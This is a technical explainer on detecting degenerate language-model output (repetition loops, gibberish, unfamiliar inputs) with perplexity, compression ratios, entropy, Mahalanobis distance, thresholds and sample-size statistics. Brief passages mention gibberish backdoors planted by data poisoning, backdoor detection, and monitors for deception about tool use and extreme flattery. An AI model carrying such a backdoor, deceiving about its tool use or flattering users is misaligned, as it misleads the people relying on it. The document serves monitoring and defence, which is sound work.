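The example has 997 four-grams, of which 220 are distinct, so the share is 78%. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, count an output as collapsed at 50% or more. They trained models to reconstruct a text from another model's internal state, using pairs of better and worse reconstructions. For a model based on Llama-3.1-8B, collapsed outputs rose from 0.6% to 28.4% over four rounds of this training. For one based on Mistral-Small-24B, they rose from 0.3% to 55.5%. Both models' scores for the information they recovered went up at the same time, so the main quality score gave no warning. (Identical outputs for different inputs, which Zhao and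 colleagues counted separately, stayed rare.)

Counting repeated phrases anywhere in a text can flag correct mathematics as a loop, because a derivation may restate the same expression many times. *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues, 2026) found that recurring phrases covered more than 60% of the text even in correct answers to school maths problems. It instead measured the longest block that repeats back to back, as a share of the whole text, and called a loop severe above 30%. The example would score 80%. Chen and Wang's similar rule requires a span of at least four tokens to occur at least five times in a row and cover at least 60 tokens.

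Phrase counts also depend on the writing system. When Du and Tanaka-Ishii transcribed ten Japanese novels into phonetic characters only, the share of repeated two-grams rose from 0.60 to 0.78. Using a single cut-off for every language would therefore be a mistake.

Exact string matching can miss a repetition loop if even one word changes. *Nougat* (2023), a model that converts images of academic papers into text, fell into repetition on 1.5% of its test pages, sometimes alternating between two sentences with a few words changed. Its repetition detector therefore uses the model's largest logit at each step, over the last 200 tokens, instead of comparing strings.

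**The compression ratio** is less sensitive to small changes. It is the size of a text in bytes divided by its size after compression with a program such as gzip, which replaces repeated stretches with short references to earlier ones. If ordinary prose compresses by a factor of 2 and the repeated part adds almost nothing to the compressed file, the example would have a ratio of nearly 10. Compressors also achieve higher ratios on longer texts, so a cut-off that suits a paragraph may be too low for a report.

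Wang and colleagues used runs of near-certain tokens to detect backdoors. Such runs can also reveal a loop while the model is still generating text, without string matching. The method counts consecutive tokens whose probability stays at or above a set threshold, and restarts the count when a token falls below it.

### Whisper's paired thresholds

OpenAI's speech-recognition model Whisper transcribes audio in 30-second segments. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022) describes a rule for redoing a segment. The software starts at temperature 0 and retries at temperatures increasing in steps of 0.2, up to 1.0, whenever the average log-probability is below −1 or the gzip ratio is above 2.4.

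An average log-probability of −1 is a perplexity of about 2.7. Whisper uses this as an upper limit, whereas *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* used it as a lower limit for open-ended writing by GPT-2. The audio largely determines what a transcript should be, so a good transcript is very predictable and even a perplexity of 2.7 is suspiciously high. A loop would easily pass Whisper's probability test, so the rule also needs the compression test.

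The published results don't show how much the rule helps. Beam search reduced the average word error rate over seven collections from 11.0% to 10.6%. Adding the retry rule didn't change the error rate on any collection, to the precision reported. Perhaps beam search had already prevented most of the loops that the rule would have caught.

Software that runs Whisper may also omit the rule. According to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), vLLM offers neither threshold. The same study tested repetition on 1,440 clips in which a known sound or phrase occurred a known number of times. The 95th percentile of written repeats divided by true repeats was 1.00 for Whisper large-v3, 18.3 for the faster turbo version, and 55.0 and 73.3 for two versions with further training on Malay. Because the true count is known, a test like this can separate a loop from a faithful transcript of someone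 repeating themselves, which no property of the text alone can do.

### MiniMax-M1's stopping rule

*MiniMax-M1* (2025) describes repetition loops that arose while training the reasoning model of the same name. The model was trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers and training reinforces the successful ones. Difficult prompts sometimes led to extremely long, repetitive responses, which produced updates large enough to destabilise training. Simple string matching failed because the repetition took too many forms. The developers instead stopped generation once each of 3,000 consecutive tokens had a probability above 0.99. They report that this prevented the instability and saved computation.

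Requiring such a long run makes false alarms very unlikely. Even if only one token in 100 of healthy text had a probability of 0.99 or below, independently of the others, the chance of 3,000 tokens in a row all exceeding 0.99 would be about one in 12 trillion. Requiring a much shorter run would be risky. In Wuhrmann and colleagues' Pythia output, runs of at least six tokens with probabilities of 0.9 or more averaged 12 to 14 tokens, depending on the subject.

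The rule also allows 3,000 wasted tokens before it acts. That is tolerable when responses can run to 40,000 tokens, but it makes the rule useless for a chatbot that writes 500. The rule would miss the 800-token loop in the example. It would also miss an endless list with one unpredictable number in each line, because each number would reset the count.

### Loops in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out long reasoning before they answer, which gives a loop more time to develop. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that open reasoning models often looped at low temperatures. Larger models tended to loop less, and models trained to imitate a stronger model looped significantly even when the stronger model rarely did. Raising the temperature reduced looping, but the reasoning was still much longer than necessary.

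*Circular Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes loops of digits from loops of whole statements. Digit loops occurred in every type of model, while statement loops were mostly confined to reasoning models. The reasoning model Qwen3-8B looped on 29.29% of prompts in LoopBench, which was designed to provoke loops, and on 3.33% and 2.50% of prompts in two other benchmarks. Unlike Pipis and colleagues, this study found no significant relationship between looping and model size. The two studies used different models and prompts, so an operator can't reliably predict from either how often a new model will loop.

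Some reasoning failures look like loops but are only responses cut off at the token limit. Ettifouri and colleagues gave a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model 100 school maths problems and a limit of 2,048 tokens. Verbatim loops made up no more than 4% of tokens, even in failed attempts, but 28% of responses hit the limit, or 22% when the researchers compressed the model's weights to 4 bits. An operator should count unfinished responses separately and check how they end. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) does this by measuring repeated four-grams and text copied from the prompt in the last part of each unfinished response.

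Ettifouri and colleagues also show how a more sophisticated use of probabilities can make loops harder to see. The monitor they criticise adds up

$$D_t = \ln p(w_t) + H_t$$

where $w_t$ is the token chosen at step $t$ and $H_t$ is the entropy of the distribution it came from. The entropy term corrects for how uncertain the model was, so $D_t$ averages zero whenever the model samples from its own distribution. In a confident loop both terms are close to zero. Ordinary perplexity at least falls during a loop, but this correction removes the fall. On artificial sequences of tokens, the monitor raised an alarm for 42% of confident loops and 63% of healthy sequences. A version with an explicit repetition signal flagged all the loops and none of the healthy sequences, though the researchers had constructed the sequences to isolate this difference.

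### Legitimate repetition and false alarms

Plenty of good text is highly predictable. Wuhrmann and colleagues found legal disclaimers, licence terms, HTML tags and stock technical phrases among their low-perplexity passages, and 21% of the six-token windows repeated part of the prompt. Quotations, tables and computer code can score low for similar reasons. Code also has a lower correlation dimension (about 5) than prose, so it would still need its own limit if that measure replaced perplexity.

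Structured output is especially hard to check because it is naturally repetitive and also prone to real loops. Under default settings, Chen and Wang found loops in none of Qwen3-4B's responses to prose-writing prompts but in 21% of its responses to prompts for structured output. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 7% and 16%. Exempting tables and JSON from the check would therefore exclude the output that most needs checking. It is better to compare output in each format with the clean reference's output in the same format, and to look for blocks that repeat exactly, since a normal table repeats its layout while its entries change.

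Requiring two signs of trouble also reduces false alarms. A quotation has low perplexity but usually few repeated four-grams. A derivation may repeat many four-grams without repeating a long block back to back. *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models* (2026) combines repeated five-grams with the transcript's length relative to the expected length. Its cut-offs came from inspecting 100 transcripts, in which healthy ones contained up to five repeated five-grams because speakers had deliberately repeated themselves. Looser and stricter cut-offs changed the number of loops found, but the compressed model still looped more than the original. In a monitor too, the change from the clean reference is likely to be more reliable than the absolute number of loops.

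False alarms do more harm when the software acts on them automatically. Chen and Wang tested DRY, a widely used sampling method that penalises tokens for extending a repeated passage. It reduced looping, but accuracy on two sets of maths problems fell by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points. When users explicitly asked for repeated text, the success rate fell from above 90% to about 10%.

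## Gibberish that scores as normal and normal text that scores as gibberish

Good text can have a high perplexity because it is short, is about an unusual subject, or is in a language the scorer handles badly. Gibberish made of common words can have an ordinary or even low perplexity. Comparing with a healthy model removes many of the false alarms, but detecting such gibberish may require a different measurement.

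### Length and punctuation

The first systematic account came from Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*. They used GPT-2 Large to score 2,786 passages from Wikipedia articles that the site's editors had rated as good. If perplexity measured quality, these passages should have had similar scores. Instead, the mean was 412 and the standard deviation 3,546. Passages shorter than 25 tokens varied the most, and the majority of them scored between 100 and 1,000. Above about 100 tokens, the scores were fairly stable. (A standard deviation more than eight times the mean also shows that a few extreme passages dominated the average, which is a good reason to average log-perplexities instead.)

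Short texts score high largely because the scorer has so little context. A two-sentence passage about the emperor Nero had a perplexity of 60.6. When Wang and colleagues scored the sentences separately, the first scored 77.3 and the second 187.9. If the first sentence has the same perplexity in both cases, the second has a perplexity of only about 40 when it follows the first. Output perplexity will therefore tend to rise when a model starts giving shorter answers, even if every answer is fine.

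Punctuation affects perplexity more than a reader would expect. Removing the last punctuation mark from each passage raised the mean perplexity from 169 to 280, and removing all punctuation raised it to 690. A full stop is usually easy to predict, so deleting it raises the average surprisal per token. If nine words have a surprisal of 5 nats each and the full stop has 0.5, the sentence has a perplexity of 95 with the full stop and 148 without it. A change in how the software trims the end of each answer could produce a similar jump.

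In a long text, one serious error can have little effect on the average. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* proves that if a model trained to copy strings of bits copies every prefix of some infinite string with complete certainty, there are other strings that it copies wrongly even though its log-perplexity on them approaches zero as they get longer. The paper's experiments compared strings of zeros with the same strings with the last bit changed to 1. As the strings grew, the model's chance of copying the final 1 fell sharply, while its log-perplexities on the two kinds of string moved closer together.

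### Subject, style and language

An odd subject can raise the perplexity of fluent text, which Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) call "the capybara problem" in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*. They asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara who is an astrophysicist. The answer was fluent, but when a model scored it without seeing the prompt, its perplexity was well above the average for both human and machine text.

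Richer language also raises perplexity. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) measured the perplexity of several continuations with OLMo2-13B. A repetitive continuation and a very simple one scored lowest, and a short, well-formed one that used the word "carrot" to describe a sound scored highest. Text from models trained to follow instructions also scored higher, because it was shorter and had more varied vocabulary and more complex sentences. This kind of training is therefore likely to raise perplexity somewhat, even if nothing goes wrong.

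Deliberate changes to the sampler can have a large effect on perplexity. A watermark, for example, shifts the model's word choices to create a statistical pattern that a detector can later recognise. *Look It Up* (2026) generated about 7,000 texts of 200 tokens with a watermark and about as many without. Median perplexity under Gemma 4 31B was 9.58 with the watermark and 4.22 without it. If an operator recorded the clean reference before switching on the watermark, every later batch would look suspicious.

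Tokenization affects perplexity even when the probability of the text stays the same. Suppose two scorers assign a sentence a total surprisal of 60 nats. If one splits it into 20 tokens and the other into 30, their perplexities are $e^{60/20}$, or about 20, and $e^{60/30}$, or about 7.4. Dividing the total surprisal by the number of bytes instead would give both the same result. The problem can also arise with a single scorer, because tokenizers often break words from less common languages into many small pieces. The rest of a word may be easy to predict after its first piece, so such a text can have a low perplexity per token but a higher total surprisal per sentence than its English translation.

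Some of these effects cancel out when you compare scores measured with the same settings. *RSQ* (2025), a study of model compression, found about the same gaps between compression methods with 512, 2,048 and 8,192 tokens of context, although the scores differed.

### Speech models that talk nonsense

*Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (Kim, Godiva and colleagues, October 2026) shows that perplexity can miss gibberish completely. The researchers tested models that listen and speak at the same time. These models also output their speech as text tokens, so a language model can score their words. Two of them, Moshi and PersonaPlex, keep only the last four minutes of conversation in memory. In 40 replayed conversations of up to an hour, both eventually produced gibberish every time, after about 13 minutes on average.

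The researchers divided the output into one-minute bins and kept those with at least three words. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled each bin as gibberish or readable. To check the labels, eight people listened to 40 clips, and their majority verdict matched Gemini's label on 36. In the other four, the majority heard gibberish that Gemini had labelled readable.

Over 2,750 bins, the perplexities of gibberish and readable speech overlapped under all three scorers, so no cut-off could separate them. The researchers also measured the speech model's *predictive entropy*, which is the entropy of its distribution over the next text token. This separated most of the gibberish clearly, as in these four examples:

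| Output | Perplexity, GPT-2 Large | Perplexity, Llama-3.1-8B | Perplexity, Mistral-7B | Predictive entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaPlex introducing itself | 86.0 | 47.6 | 35.5 | 0.16 |
| Moshi chatting about a book | 36.8 | 30.5 | 19.1 | 0.11 |
| PersonaPlex, mostly the word "of" | 3.5 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.42 |
| Moshi, mostly the word "a" | 5.2 | 4.2 | 4.7 | 6.54 |

Perplexity and predictive entropy differ because they use different distributions. Perplexity depends on how well an outside scorer predicts each generated token from the preceding words, while predictive entropy depends on how widely the speech model spread its probability before sampling the token.

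Sampling widens the gap between the model's own entropy and the perplexity an outside scorer measures. Moshi and PersonaPlex drew text tokens at temperatures below 1 from only the 25 most probable options, whereas Kim and colleagues calculated entropy from the full distribution. In one test, they played the same 90 seconds of audio to a freshly started model and to one that had already run through a long conversation. The entropy was 0.28 nats for the fresh model and 7.76 nats for the other, equivalent to an even choice among about 2,300 tokens. With only 25 tokens to choose from, the entropy of the distribution being sampled cannot exceed ln 25, or 3.22 nats. Judging by the examples, the tokens that remained were mostly common short words, and a string of those soon becomes easy for an outside scorer to predict.

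By contrast, the models with gibberish backdoors in the poisoning experiments had learned to produce random characters or tokens from a large vocabulary, and perplexity rose by hundreds. Gibberish can therefore be relied on to raise perplexity only when it is improbable.

Predictive entropy can only be computed from the model's full probabilities, which some of the speech models did not expose, so the main results rely on Gemini's labels. It would also miss a confident failure, such as a loop or a memorised payload. The separation between healthy speech and gibberish may be unusually clean in speech models, because they produce a text token 12.5 times a second and most of those tokens are padding. Padding is presumably easy to predict, which would keep the entropy of healthy speech near zero. An ordinary text model has several plausible next tokens at many more positions, so the entropy of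 its healthy output would be higher and closer to that of gibberish.

The gibberish began after the sliding memory discarded its first entry, and the experiments identified this loss as a cause. Keeping that entry while the rest of the memory moved on as usual prevented gibberish in every test run.

Steps between the model and the scorer can hide gibberish as well. In *Are These Even Words?*, de Oliveira, Peer and colleagues (2025) generated speech that sounded natural but contained no real words, then tested several scores based on perplexity. SpeechLMScore, which works directly on audio tokens, could not distinguish the gibberish from recorded talks. The best results came from TWIST, an audio model built from a text model, and from scoring transcripts of the speech with GPT-2.

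The perplexity of the transcripts correlated better with pronunciation errors when the transcriber was weaker. On speech that a model had generated from silent video, the correlation was 0.477 with the transcriber QuartzNet and 0.378 with the more capable Parakeet. On noisy recordings, it was 0.452 with QuartzNet and 0.136 with Parakeet. De Oliveira and colleagues explain that Parakeet handles noise better, so it tends to produce more coherent text even from damaged speech. Spelling correction or automatic clean-up before scoring could hide a text model's faults in the same way.

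### A summariser given unfamiliar material

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, tested whether perplexity reveals when an undamaged model is working on something unlike its training data. They trained the summarising model PEGASUS on BBC news articles, then gave it news from other publishers, Reddit posts and conversations. Some of its summaries were obvious failures, such as "All images are copyrighted", which was common for CNN articles.

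They calculated each summary's perplexity from the summariser's own probabilities. They also measured how far the summary's internal representation lay from those of BBC summaries, using the two distances explained below. The table gives each measure's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random summary of unfamiliar material as more unusual than a random summary of BBC news.

| Material | Perplexity | Mahalanobis distance | Relative Mahalanobis distance |
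|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail | 0.424 | 0.944 | 0.958 |
| News from 38 publishers | 0.665 | 0.933 | 0.962 |
| Reddit posts | 0.909 | 0.985 | 0.998 |
| Forum discussions | 0.800 | 0.973 | 0.993 |
| Chat conversations | 0.851 | 0.985 | 0.998 |

An AUROC of 0.424 is worse than guessing. In a random pair of one CNN/Daily Mail summary and one BBC summary, the unfamiliar CNN/Daily Mail summary would have the higher perplexity only 42.4% of the time. Stock sentences such as the copyright notice may be part of the reason, since a model can assign them high probability. Treating low perplexity as suspicious instead would raise the AUROC for CNN/Daily Mail to 0.576 but lower it for Reddit from 0.909 to 0.091.

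The results were worse for a model that translates English into French. Across nine test collections, perplexity's AUROC ranged from 0.343 to 0.657. The relative distance between outputs did much better on eight of them, at 0.786 or above, but scored only 0.355 on legal texts. The legal collection shared more of its vocabulary with the training data than any other, which may be why no method detected it as unfamiliar.

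### How relative Mahalanobis distance works

1. Collect a reference. Ren and colleagues took 10,000 examples from the BBC training data, each with its human-written summary.

2. Turn each summary into a vector. As the model processes a summary, its last layer produces a list of numbers for every token. Averaging these lists gives one vector, $w$, for the whole summary.

3. Describe the reference vectors by their mean $\mu$ and their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each coordinate varies and which coordinates vary together.

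4. Calculate how far a new summary lies from the mean, relative to the normal variation:

$$\text{MD}(w) = (w-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(w-\mu)$$

With a single coordinate, this is the squared number of standard deviations from the mean. A shift of 5 from the mean gives 25 if the standard deviation is 1 and 0.25 if it is 10.

5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a broad background collection. The researchers ran the summariser on 10,000 general web pages and used the summaries it produced.

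6. Subtract the background distance from the reference distance:

$$\text{RMD}(w) = \text{MD}_{\text{BBC}}(w) - \text{MD}_{\text{background}}(w)$$

A positive score suggests that the summary is unlike the BBC reference, and a negative one suggests that it belongs with the reference. Suppose two summaries both lie at a distance of 40 from the BBC reference, so the plain distance ranks them equally. One is a strangely worded news summary at a distance of 60 from the background, so it scores 40 − 60 = −20. The other summarizes a Reddit story and lies at a distance of 25 from the background, so it scores 40 − 25 = +15.

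If the vectors in each collection follow a Gaussian distribution, each distance equals −2 times the log-probability density, plus a constant. Subtracting the background distance from the BBC distance therefore gives twice the log-ratio of the background density to the BBC density, plus a constant. This relative distance corrects for general oddness much as a clean copy's probabilities do in the log-ratio test.

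### What perplexity still did well

On familiar material, perplexity remained useful for ranking quality. People rated 100 summaries from each of four collections on a scale from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared these ratings with perplexity using Kendall's tau. Tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. For BBC articles, summaries with lower perplexity tended to get higher ratings, with a tau of 0.256. Ignoring ties, the two rankings agreed on about 63% of pairs. For chat conversations, tau fell to 0.068.

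The relative distance did worse than perplexity on the BBC articles alone, with a tau of only 0.053, but better across all the collections together, with 0.385 compared with 0.300 for perplexity. Adding each summary's percentile ranks on the two measures gave a tau of 0.415 across all the collections and 0.250 on the BBC articles, where it was almost as good as perplexity alone. An operator who has both scores therefore has little reason to use only one.

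### Later evidence on distances

Perplexity again did poorly in a later experiment with the same type of summariser. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) reports its AUROC as 0.417 on CNN/Daily Mail and 0.826 on Reddit. The plain Mahalanobis distance between outputs again did very well on Reddit, at 0.971, but scored only 0.627 on CNN/Daily Mail, far below the 0.944 that Ren and colleagues had found. How well a distance measure performs can evidently depend a lot on the details of the experiment.

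Hofmann and colleagues argue that averaging over tokens hides some anomalies. For example, if each normal text has two tokens, at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and each abnormal text has two tokens, at (−1, 1) and (1, −1), both average to (0, 0), so no distance between averages can distinguish them. Their method learns which tokens to give more weight and compares the weighted averages. It scored 0.935 on CNN/Daily Mail and 0.987 on Reddit.

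Distance from normal text can also rank cases backwards. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) summarised how a small model's internal state changed from layer to layer as it read a text, then measured how far that summary was from those of normal texts. On a collection of hateful and ordinary tweets, this distance had an AUROC of 0.444, where chance is 0.5. A classifier trained on labelled examples reached 0.644 with the same measurements, so they did contain useful information.

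The cause was a difference in spread. A group's average squared distance from a reference point is the squared distance from that point to the group's centre, plus the group's variance around its centre. If normal texts are centred on the reference with a variance of 4, their average squared distance is 4. If unusual texts are centred 1 unit away with a variance of 1, theirs is 1 + 1, or 2, so they look more normal although their centre is farther away. The outputs of a model that has lost variety would be tightly clustered, so a distance measure could wrongly score them as normal too.

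Saghir also found that message length can make a detector look far better than it is. One method's AUROC for detecting spam fell from 0.919 to 0.530 when the test compared only messages of similar length.

Perplexity and distance have also helped modestly in detecting fluent misbehaviour. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained a safety classifier without examples of seven kinds of failure, including deception about tool use and extreme flattery. They set the alarm threshold using safe conversations of a familiar kind. The classifier alone caught 39% of the failures on average, and adding both measures raised this to 45%. Such measures can also flag text that is merely unfamiliar, so Feng and colleagues included 500 harmless conversations in Swahili to count these false alarms.

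### Subtracting the clean model's score

The simplest way to correct for subject, style and language is the paired comparison described earlier, where a clean model continues the same prompt and the operator subtracts the log-perplexity of that continuation. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, by Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), applies a related idea to a single text by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to it before and after further training.

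Subtraction doesn't correct for differences in length. If the monitored model writes 20 tokens where the clean one writes 200, its score will probably be higher for that reason alone. Cutting both continuations to the same number of tokens before scoring fixes this. The operator should still record the original lengths, because a sudden change in them may also be a sign of degeneration.

The difference in log-perplexity between a damaged model's reply and a clean model's can also be negative. If a clean speech model gave a reply with a perplexity of 53.5 and the damaged one repeated "of" over and over with a perplexity of 3.5, the difference would be about −2.7 nats. Gibberish that scored about the same as the clean reply would go undetected because the difference would be near zero.

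### Dividing by the expected score

Binoculars, the method that Hans and colleagues developed to spot machine-written text, needs neither the prompt nor a clean copy of the monitored model. It divides a text's log-perplexity by the value that a second language model would lead one to expect. For models $M_1$ and $M_2$ and a text $s$ of $L$ tokens, the score is

$$B(s) = \frac{-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \ln M_1(x_i \mid x_{<i})}{-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\sum_{v} M_1(v \mid x_{<i})\,\ln M_2(v \mid x_{<i})}$$

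where $x_{<i}$ means the tokens before position $i$ and $v$ runs over the whole vocabulary. The numerator is the ordinary log-perplexity. The denominator, called the log cross-perplexity, is the average surprisal under $M_2$ if $M_1$ had chosen every token. The models must share a tokenizer.

An odd subject raises both the log-perplexity and the expected value it is divided by, so the score can stay the same. A plain passage with a log-perplexity of 1.0 and an expected value of 1.25 scores 0.8, and so does a strange one with 2.4 and 3.0. Hans and colleagues classify a text as machine-written if it scores below 0.901, and the capybara text scored 0.73. With two versions of the Falcon model as scorers, the method detected over 90% of ChatGPT's texts in three collections while misclassifying only 0.01% of human ones. Asking a model to write like a pirate lowered the detection rate more than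 any other change of style, but only by 1%.

A healthy model's output should score as machine-written, so a monitor would instead look for a rise in the score. Human text averages about 1, and random sequences of tokens averaged about 1.35 when Hans and colleagues scored them. The ratio should therefore be able to detect this kind of gibberish without mistaking every unusual subject for a fault.

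The correction is much less useful for detecting repetition. In the earlier example, 200 ordinary tokens are followed by 800 tokens of a loop. Suppose the ordinary part alone would score 0.80. If both scorers give each repeated token a probability of 0.99 and one alternative the remaining 0.01, the expected surprisal in the loop is about 0.056 nats per token. The loop then adds so little to the numerator or the denominator that the whole text scores about 0.77. Ordinary perplexity falls from 20 to 1.8 on the same text, so the correction removes most of the evidence of repetition.

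Memorised text can also pass as normal output. The US Constitution scored 0.76, and the method classified 3 of the 11 famous texts that Hans and colleagues tried as machine-written. In languages that the Falcon models handle badly, including Urdu and Bulgarian, it often classified machine-written text as human. These errors would be false alarms for a monitor, and Hans and colleagues suggest that a pair of models with better multilingual training would reduce them.

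## From scores to an alarm: baselines, thresholds and sample sizes

Scores vary even when nothing is wrong, because generation is random and some prompts have less predictable answers than others. Before setting an alarm, an operator has to measure this normal variation on the clean reference.

### Recording the baseline

The baseline is a set of scores for clean text, made with the same prompts, sampling settings, text length and scorer that the monitor will use later. A change in length alone can look like a fault. Using GPT-2 Large as the scorer, Jiang and colleagues measured a perplexity of about 15 for 1,024-token web passages and about 26 for 128-token passages from the same collection. If an operator recorded the baseline on long samples and later tested short ones, the measured perplexity could rise by about 70% with no fault in the model.

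Empty outputs need a separate count because they have no tokens to score. If the software silently dropped them, a model that returned nothing for half its prompts could still have a normal average.

The operator sets the limits at quantiles of the clean scores. With 1,000 clean scores, for example, the upper limit might be the fifth highest and the lower limit the fifth lowest. If the model hasn't changed, a new score is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,001, so its chance of exceeding the upper limit is 5 in 1,001, or about 0.5%. Its chance of falling below the lower limit is the same. A healthy batch of 300 outputs will therefore produce about three flags on average. This calculation doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution, but the number of clean scores limits how strict the alarm can be. Even an upper limit at the highest of 1,000 clean scores will flag about one healthy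 output in 1,000, so a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 requires about 10,000 clean samples.

Comparing each output with a clean continuation of the same prompt allows tighter limits. In the earlier example of pairing, log-perplexity had a standard deviation of 0.6 from differences between prompts and 0.2 from random sampling. A limit four standard deviations above the mean would be 12.5 times the typical perplexity without pairing, but only about 3 times the perplexity of the clean continuation with pairing.

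*A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a design that would also suit a perplexity monitor. Kaplan draws two clean samples from the unmodified model for each prompt and compares each modified version with their average. The two clean samples come from the same distribution, so their expected difference is zero, and the spread of the differences shows how noisy the measurement is. In a pilot with only one clean sample per prompt, about half the variance in the results was common to all the modified versions, because an unusually good or bad clean sample shifted every comparison.

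Kaplan also includes versions of the model with known damage to check that the measurement responds to it. The operator of a perplexity monitor could similarly add some shuffled text and a few artificial loops to a test batch to check that both limits work.

### Changing the scorer

Published cut-offs such as 50 and 100 may be useless with a different scorer. A limit of 50 would flag the ordinary self-introduction in Kim and colleagues' speech experiments if GPT-2 Large scored it, but not if Mistral-7B did.

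No fixed factor converts one scorer's scores to the other's either, since the two differed by a factor of 2.4 on that introduction but almost agreed on the gibberish made mostly of the word "of". An operator who changes the scorer should therefore rescore the stored clean outputs with the new one and recalculate the quantiles.

### Averaging over tokens

Faults that push perplexity in opposite directions can cancel within a single text, as they can across a set of samples. Suppose a 1,000-token output has 500 tokens of a loop, each with a probability of 0.99, and 500 tokens of gibberish with a perplexity of 400. The perplexity of the whole text is

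$$\exp\left(\frac{500\,(-\ln 0.99) + 500 \ln 400}{1000}\right) = \exp(3.00) \approx 20$$

This is a normal score for many scorers, although none of the text is usable.

Sliding windows solve this problem. The software scores the text once, then averages the log-probabilities over tokens 1 to 50, 2 to 51, and so on, and records the highest and lowest window perplexities. Here the highest is about 400 and the lowest about 1.01, so both limits would raise an alarm.

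Windows also help detect short faults. Jiang and colleagues replaced 13 tokens in each 128-token passage, which added about 68 nats of surprisal per passage, judging by the rise in perplexity. Those 68 nats would raise the perplexity of a 1,024-token text by only 7%, but if they all fell within a 50-token window, they would nearly quadruple that window's perplexity.

But using windows gives a healthy text more chances to cross a limit. If 1% of healthy 50-token windows cross a limit, a text with 20 separate windows has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the windows are independent. The operator should therefore record the highest and lowest window scores in each clean text and set the limits from the quantiles of those values. Longer texts have more windows, so their highest and lowest scores tend to be more extreme, and the comparison still requires texts of equal length.

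Another option is to require the fault to persist. Kim and colleagues measure repeated four-word sequences over windows of 32 words. They mark the start of repetition at the first of two consecutive windows that exceed the limit, so that a single repeated phrase does not count.

### Averaging over samples

Averaging perplexities gives very different results from averaging log-perplexities. Suppose 299 outputs have a perplexity of 20 and one is random tokens with a perplexity of 50,000. The mean perplexity is about 187, while the mean log-perplexity corresponds to a perplexity of only 20.5. One bad output greatly raises the mean perplexity, but one odd healthy text could have the same effect. The mean log-perplexity is steadier, but it barely changes when a single output fails. It is better to track the mean log-perplexity for broad shifts and check individual scores for rare failures.

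Averaging can make corruption in a small share of passages hard to detect. When Jiang and colleagues made the 13-token replacement in 10% of passages, pooled perplexity rose only from 26.0 to 27.4.

In this illustrative example, a clean model's log-perplexities have a mean of 3.0 (a perplexity of about 20) and a standard deviation of 0.4. After a fault, 1% of outputs are corrupt and have a log-perplexity of 6.0 (a perplexity of about 400). The operator draws 300 samples.

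The corruption raises the expected mean by 0.01 × 3.0, or 0.03. The standard error of the mean is 0.4/√300, or 0.023, so the shift is about 1.3 standard errors. An alarm set at two standard errors would usually miss it.

Checking each sample works much better. A cut-off at a perplexity of 100 would catch every corrupt output in this example, and the chance that a batch contains at least one is

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 95\%$$

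But if only one output in 10,000 is corrupt, the same batch has a 3% chance of containing one. The table gives the chance of drawing at least one corrupt output for different rates and sample sizes.

| Share of outputs that are corrupt | 300 samples | 3,000 samples | 30,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | 26% | 95% |

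As a rule of thumb, the number of samples needed for a 95% chance of seeing a failure at least once is about three divided by the failure's rate. *Time-Anchored Diffusion Language Models* (Paul, Rout and colleagues, 2026) uses 5,000 samples to evaluate its models, which would be enough to give that chance for a failure that affects one output in 1,670. But such a rare failure would barely change the average score, so someone would still have to check the individual scores.

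The example understates the false alarm rate. The cut-off of 100 is four standard deviations above the clean mean, so if scores were normally distributed, only about 3 in 100,000 healthy outputs would exceed it. Real score distributions have heavier tails, because some healthy outputs are very short or full of names and code. If 0.5% of healthy outputs exceeded the cut-off, 78% of healthy batches would contain at least one of them. The limits should therefore come from quantiles of the clean scores, not from their mean and standard deviation.

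Extreme samples can also make an average too uncertain to use. In *Diffusion Language Models as Open Quantum Systems*, Tanaka, Akamatsu and colleagues (2026) tested a sampling method that lets a diffusion model erase and rewrite tokens. When they applied it early in generation to one model, perplexity fell from 21.1 to 18.2 over 128 samples, but its standard error grew from 1.6 to 6.6, so the fall could easily have been chance. The share of repeated seven-token sequences rose by 4.0 percentage points with a standard error of only 0.5, which is clear evidence of a change.

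### Testing whether two batches differ

One output from each of two models says little about whether the models differ, because each is a single random draw. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) therefore recommends comparing distributions of outputs. A permutation test is a simple way to do this:

1. Choose a statistic, such as the difference in mean log-perplexity between the clean and new batches.
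2. Pool the scores, randomly relabel them as clean or new, and recalculate the statistic.
3. Repeat step 2 many times and count how often the relabelled difference is at least as large as the real one.

If this happens $c$ times in $B$ relabellings, the p-value is $(1+c)/(B+1)$. With 999 relabellings, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. When the batches share prompts, the operator should swap labels only within each prompt, to preserve the pairing. Saving the same output twice doesn't create another independent sample, but if the model independently writes the same text twice, both copies should stay in.

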